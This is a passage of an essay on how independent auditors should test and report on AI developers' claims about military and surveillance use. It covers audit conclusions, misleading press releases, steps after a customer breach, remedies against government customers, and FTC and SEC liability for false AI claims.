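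Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. The case for legislation is convincing, but it doesn't show that agreed terms should go unchecked until a law passes. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into statute and direct the GAO to inspect compliance, which would answer the complaint that a private company was making the rules. Congress would also need to give the GAO an enforceable right to foreign-intelligence records, or the surveillance limit would remain harder to inspect than the weapons limit.

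## Reporting the result and responding to a breach

Readers will rely on the exact words of the auditor's conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that no customer used its models for mass surveillance of Americans during 2027, but one customer, a defence department, keeps the auditor off its classified network. The conclusion the auditor can support then depends on the evidence from the other customers and on how the developer worded the claim.

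### Four possible conclusions

The IAASB's ISAE 3000 and the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an American standard for audits of listed companies' accounts, describe the same four conclusions. AS 3105 covers missing evidence in more detail, though it does not govern audits of AI claims.

| Conclusion | Meaning | When it applies if the classified network was closed |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim is right in all material respects. | The claim leaves out classified deployments, and the evidence supports the rest. |
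| Qualified | The claim is right except for one identified matter. | The missing evidence could affect only a limited part of the claim. |
| Adverse | The claim is wrong. | The auditor found a violation elsewhere, such as at a police force. |
| Disclaimer | The auditor reaches no conclusion. | The missing evidence could change the answer to the whole claim. |

The hardest choice is between a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer. Under AS 3105, the choice depends on how important the missing work is to forming an opinion. The auditor should disclaim even if the classified network carries only 2% of the developer's requests, because an intelligence agency is more likely than a hospital to conduct surveillance, and a single case of surveillance would disprove the claim. A qualified conclusion would suit a claim that staff reviewed every flag within two working days, if the auditor could not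 check a few reviewers who work on the classified network.

AS 3105 adds that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes a significant restriction. Here the developer is the client, but its customer is refusing access. The evidence is missing either way, so the conclusion should be the same, though the report should name who refused. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, and cite AS 3105 in support. The standard's rule on client restrictions is milder, because a disclaimer does not imply that the claim is false. An adverse inference would also be unfair to a developer that wanted the auditor to have access.

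The PCAOB requires a qualified conclusion to include the word "except" or "exception" and rejects "subject to" as too weak. The exception must also concern what the missing evidence might have shown. An auditor could write "except for any late reviews we might have found on the classified network" but not "except for the limits on our access."

If the auditor finds a violation at a police force and is also denied access to the classified network, ISAE 3000 requires the report to describe both. The conclusion should be adverse, because the police violation already disproves the claim that no customer violates the developer's usage policy.

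A developer can avoid a disclaimer by making a narrower claim. Under AS 3105, a narrower assignment is not a scope limitation, provided the auditor gets everything needed for the narrower question. An auditor could therefore give an unqualified conclusion on a claim about only the developer's commercial service. This is legitimate if the developer's public promise has the same limit. If the developer still promises "no customer" on its website, the auditor has checked a narrower claim than the one the public reads.

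### A model conclusion

Suppose the auditor tested the developer's own civilian service, carved out the integrator that supplies police forces, and could not examine the classified deployment. The conclusion might read:

> The developer claims that no customer used its models for mass surveillance of Americans, as defined in the published criteria, between 1 January and 31 December 2027. We express no conclusion on this claim as a whole, because we could not examine use by every customer and one violation would make the claim false. In our opinion, on the developer's own service, the classifier ran on every request and staff reviewed every flag within two working days, in all material respects, throughout the period. We also searched this service's usage records and questioned 12 customers. Based on that work, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that a customer of this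 service used the models for mass surveillance. Our conclusion on use gives limited assurance, which is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. We did not examine the integrator's controls or records. The developer relies on the integrator's customers to approve each use in writing and keep a record of it, but we did not test whether they did. The defence department refused to give us its usage records and approvals or let us interview its staff. The developer does not hold this evidence, so we express no conclusion about use on the classified network.

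The disclaimer comes first because the favourable findings about the civilian service would otherwise overshadow it.

The developer's press release might then announce: "Independent audit finds no misuse of our AI for mass surveillance. Auditors examined a full year of records and confirmed that our safeguards worked." Each phrase has some basis in the auditor's conclusion, but the announcement applies findings about one service to every customer, presents limited assurance as a firm result, and omits the disclaimer. An accurate version would read: "An auditor found that our safeguards worked throughout 2027 on our own service and saw no sign of mass surveillance there. It did not check our integrator, and the defence department refused it access, so it could not say whether our claim is true."

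ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to read everything else in a document that contains the audit report and raise any material inconsistencies. This rule may not cover a press release that only quotes the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary along with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The audit contract should require the same statement for press releases and let the auditor publish a correction.

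### What the public version must keep

A developer may have good reasons to withhold the names of military units, the thresholds of its classifiers, or the methods people used to get around them. But the public version of the audit report still needs to state the exact claim audited, the period covered, and which deployment routes the auditor did and did not cover. It should also list any evidence the auditor was refused and the customer-side controls the auditor assumed were working.

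If the report omits the period it covers, someone could cite a 2027 result in 2029. If it omits the assumed controls, a reader would not know that the result depends on police officers filling in approval forms that nobody checked. The auditor, not the client, should write the list of refused evidence, because AS 3105 makes the auditor responsible for describing the scope.

The public version of an audit report should keep any words that would make a reader trust the claim less. The public versions of PwC's Facebook assessments would probably have failed this standard, because outsiders could not see the test results behind the favourable conclusions.

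When the existence of a deployment is secret, the auditor could write that the conclusion "does not cover any classified government use", whether or not there is any. If the government objects even to that sentence, the auditor should not publish a conclusion about all customers. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redaction to arbitration and giving the full report to the company's board. An arbitrator could settle a dispute over trade secrets but could not order a government to declassify anything.

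### When a report stops being valid

An audit report covering 2027 remains evidence about that year. But people will also use it to judge what the developer is doing now, and it can quickly go out of date for that purpose. It should therefore include the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose, covering at least the model version, the safety settings and the deployment route.

Different changes make different parts of a report out of date. After a new model is released, the findings about refusals no longer apply and the classifier's accuracy may change, but the finding about the contract still holds. A contract amendment makes that finding out of date and may change the criteria for all the others. For example, a report on the first text of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement would have been out of date as soon as the additional surveillance wording took effect. A new integrator adds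 a route that nobody has examined, so any statement about all routes no longer applies.

A new kind of customer can matter as much. OpenAI says it would need a new agreement to serve the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. A report that relied on those agencies being excluded should lapse on the day OpenAI signs such an agreement.

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who learns of facts that might have altered the report has to respond, but has no duty to look for them after the report date. The contract should therefore require the developer to report these changes in advance if they are planned, and within, say, five working days if they are not. For a classified deployment, the department could confirm every three months that the model, the contract and the connected systems are unchanged. If no confirmation arrived, the findings about that deployment would lapse.

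Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review, and they warn auditors against overreacting. They also propose a public tracker showing each company's latest audit conclusions. This would help because old reports stay online and can still look valid.

### After a breach is found

Suppose that in March 2028, two months after the report, a police analyst tells the auditor that colleagues used the integrator's tool in 2027 to compile profiles of 3,000 people who had attended protests. The time limits below are examples.

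1. Preserve the evidence. On the same day, the auditor asks the developer and the integrator to stop deleting the relevant records. They copy the requests, answers, approvals and access logs, and compute a hash of each file. Nobody questions the police unit until the copies are safe.
2. Tell the developer. Within 24 hours, the auditor informs a named executive outside the sales team and a committee of the board. The message gives the suspected breach, the evidence so far and what remains uncertain, but not the analyst's name.
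3. Let the customer respond. The police force has ten working days to explain and to produce its own records. The profiles might come from a training exercise with invented names, or officers might have built them under a court order that the criteria permit. The auditor keeps the reply on file with the evidence.
4. Correct or suspend. The developer and the integrator decide what to do, since an auditor who made this decision would later be checking their own work. They might disconnect the tool from the protest records, require the force to delete the profiles, or close the unit's accounts.
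5. Inform those who relied on the claim. The developer corrects the claim wherever it published it and writes to the customers and investors who received the report. The auditor withdraws or amends the report. The correction states which limit the customer broke, when, on what scale and whether the use has stopped.

If the harm is continuing, the fourth step should come before the third. A developer could suspend one unit's access for ten days while waiting for an explanation, and restore it if the explanation is satisfactory. The suspension can also be narrow, as when Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions and left the others running.

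The fifth step is necessary even if the police force apologises and deletes everything, because the claim that no customer did this in 2027 is still false. The people in the profiles have the most at stake but are unlikely to read the report, so the contract should specify who tells them about the breach, if the law allows it.

A developer that finds a breach before the audit ends can rewrite its claim to say that one customer broke the limit and how. The auditor could then give an unqualified conclusion if the evidence shows that the new claim is complete. This seems a good incentive to disclose breaches, because the developer can get a favourable report only by admitting the breach.

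On a classified network, each step depends on the customer. The copies stay in the department's building. The auditor may be able to tell the developer only that someone has broken the surveillance limit, and the developer may be unable to cut off the customer's access. The developer's remaining remedies are those in the contract.

### Remedies against a government customer

If the government breaches a standard federal contract, the supplier can usually get only money, and only afterwards, through a process set by the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman expects a dispute over how a model is used to take months or years to resolve, and notes that the government can change such a contract unilaterally or end it for its own convenience. Money is a poor remedy for a prohibited use, because if an agency used a model to track Americans but paid every bill, the developer would have lost little that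 a court could compensate.

Other-transaction agreements fall outside that Act, according to the Department's guide, so their only dispute procedures are the ones the parties write in. This is a weakness if the agreement includes none, but it also leaves the parties free to write better ones. They could agree, for example, that the Department will pause a disputed use for 14 days while an arbitrator with a security clearance examines it. The Department is unlikely to accept such a clause for combat operations, but it might accept one for the analysis of commercial data about Americans.

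When a model reaches the military through an integrator, the developer may have no contract with the government for that use. The developer would then have to complain to the integrator, which would have to confront the government, possibly its largest customer.

The only remedy OpenAI names is termination, which would withdraw the model from every office in the Department, including those that use it to schedule maintenance. OpenAI might also be unable to withdraw it, since officials reportedly would have used government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement.

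The developer also has to consider retaliation. When the Washington appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, it described the danger as Anthropic altering Claude's design so that it would not perform functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The word "deems" matters because, if the two sides disagreed about whether a use broke the contract, the Department could rely on its own reading to designate a developer that trained its next model to refuse that use.

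CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, quotes the dissenting judge's view that the ruling makes a contractor a supply chain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Department considers unreasonable. The court also accepted that Anthropic could object after its exclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that the Department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, 16 days after the decision, and rejected Anthropic's objections on 3 June. By then the damage may already have been serious. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

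The legal position may change. Morse expects the full Washington court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Department.

Publishing an auditor's finding should be legally safer than blocking a use, because it does not change what the model does. But publication may not be safe enough, because the Department listed even a question about an operation among its reasons for designating Anthropic. A developer would be better protected if the contract named the auditor in advance, required both parties to accept publication, and required suspected breaches to also be reported to the Department's inspector general. The developer would then be following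 an agreed procedure, which would make it harder to accuse of starting a dispute.

### What a false claim can cost

The developer can also be liable to the public for what it promised. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive them. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. The boycott of OpenAI in March 2026 is evidence that promises about military use matter to some people when they choose a chatbot.

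The penalties for a first deception are often small. In 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. IntelliVision agreed to stop making unsupported claims that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, and paid nothing. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek heavy fines from one that breaks an earlier order, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019.

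Securities law protects investors from false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through voice system removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine. The law also covers private companies. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $40 million by presenting work done by people as automation.

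These cases concerned what a company's own product did, which its managers could check. A developer whose customer secretly broke the rules has a better defence, because most securities fraud claims require proof that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The defence is weaker in a public share offering, where investors can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving intent. This could soon matter to Anthropic, which Reuters reports is expected to go public.

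Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives a developer only partial legal protection. OpenAI's stated confidence that mass surveillance "cannot happen" sounds like an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that said it was confident might mislead investors in this way if it did not disclose that it could not see its customer's prompts.

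### More audits or vaguer promises

Liability gives a developer a reason to have a specific claim audited, but also a reason to avoid making one. Courts generally treat statements such as "we are committed to responsible use" as too vague to deceive anyone. Replacing a "no customer" claim with that sentence would reduce a developer's legal risk immediately and cost much less than an audit.

An audit can also increase the developer's legal risk. A favourable report helps show that the developer had a reasonable basis for its claim, but a report of a breach establishes when the developer knew about it. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million because it had told investors that data misuse was only a possibility when it already knew of a case. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is better not to audit, especially on a classified network, where nobody else is likely to discover a breach.

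Liability alone will probably make developers' promises about military use vaguer, but pressure from other people can have the opposite effect. OpenAI made its surveillance wording more specific within days of objections from users and employees, even though this gave critics more to hold it to. Once a developer has to be specific to keep its customers or staff, liability gives it a reason to check that its claims are true. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defence. A health ministry could do this now, but the Department of War has been trying to remove developers' limits, so Congress would probably have to impose the requirement.

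Auditors face a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and that small audit firms may therefore refuse the riskiest work. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as it doesn't create cases where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. Military auditors may especially need this protection, because an auditor with a security clearance might not be allowed to show a court the evidence behind the report.
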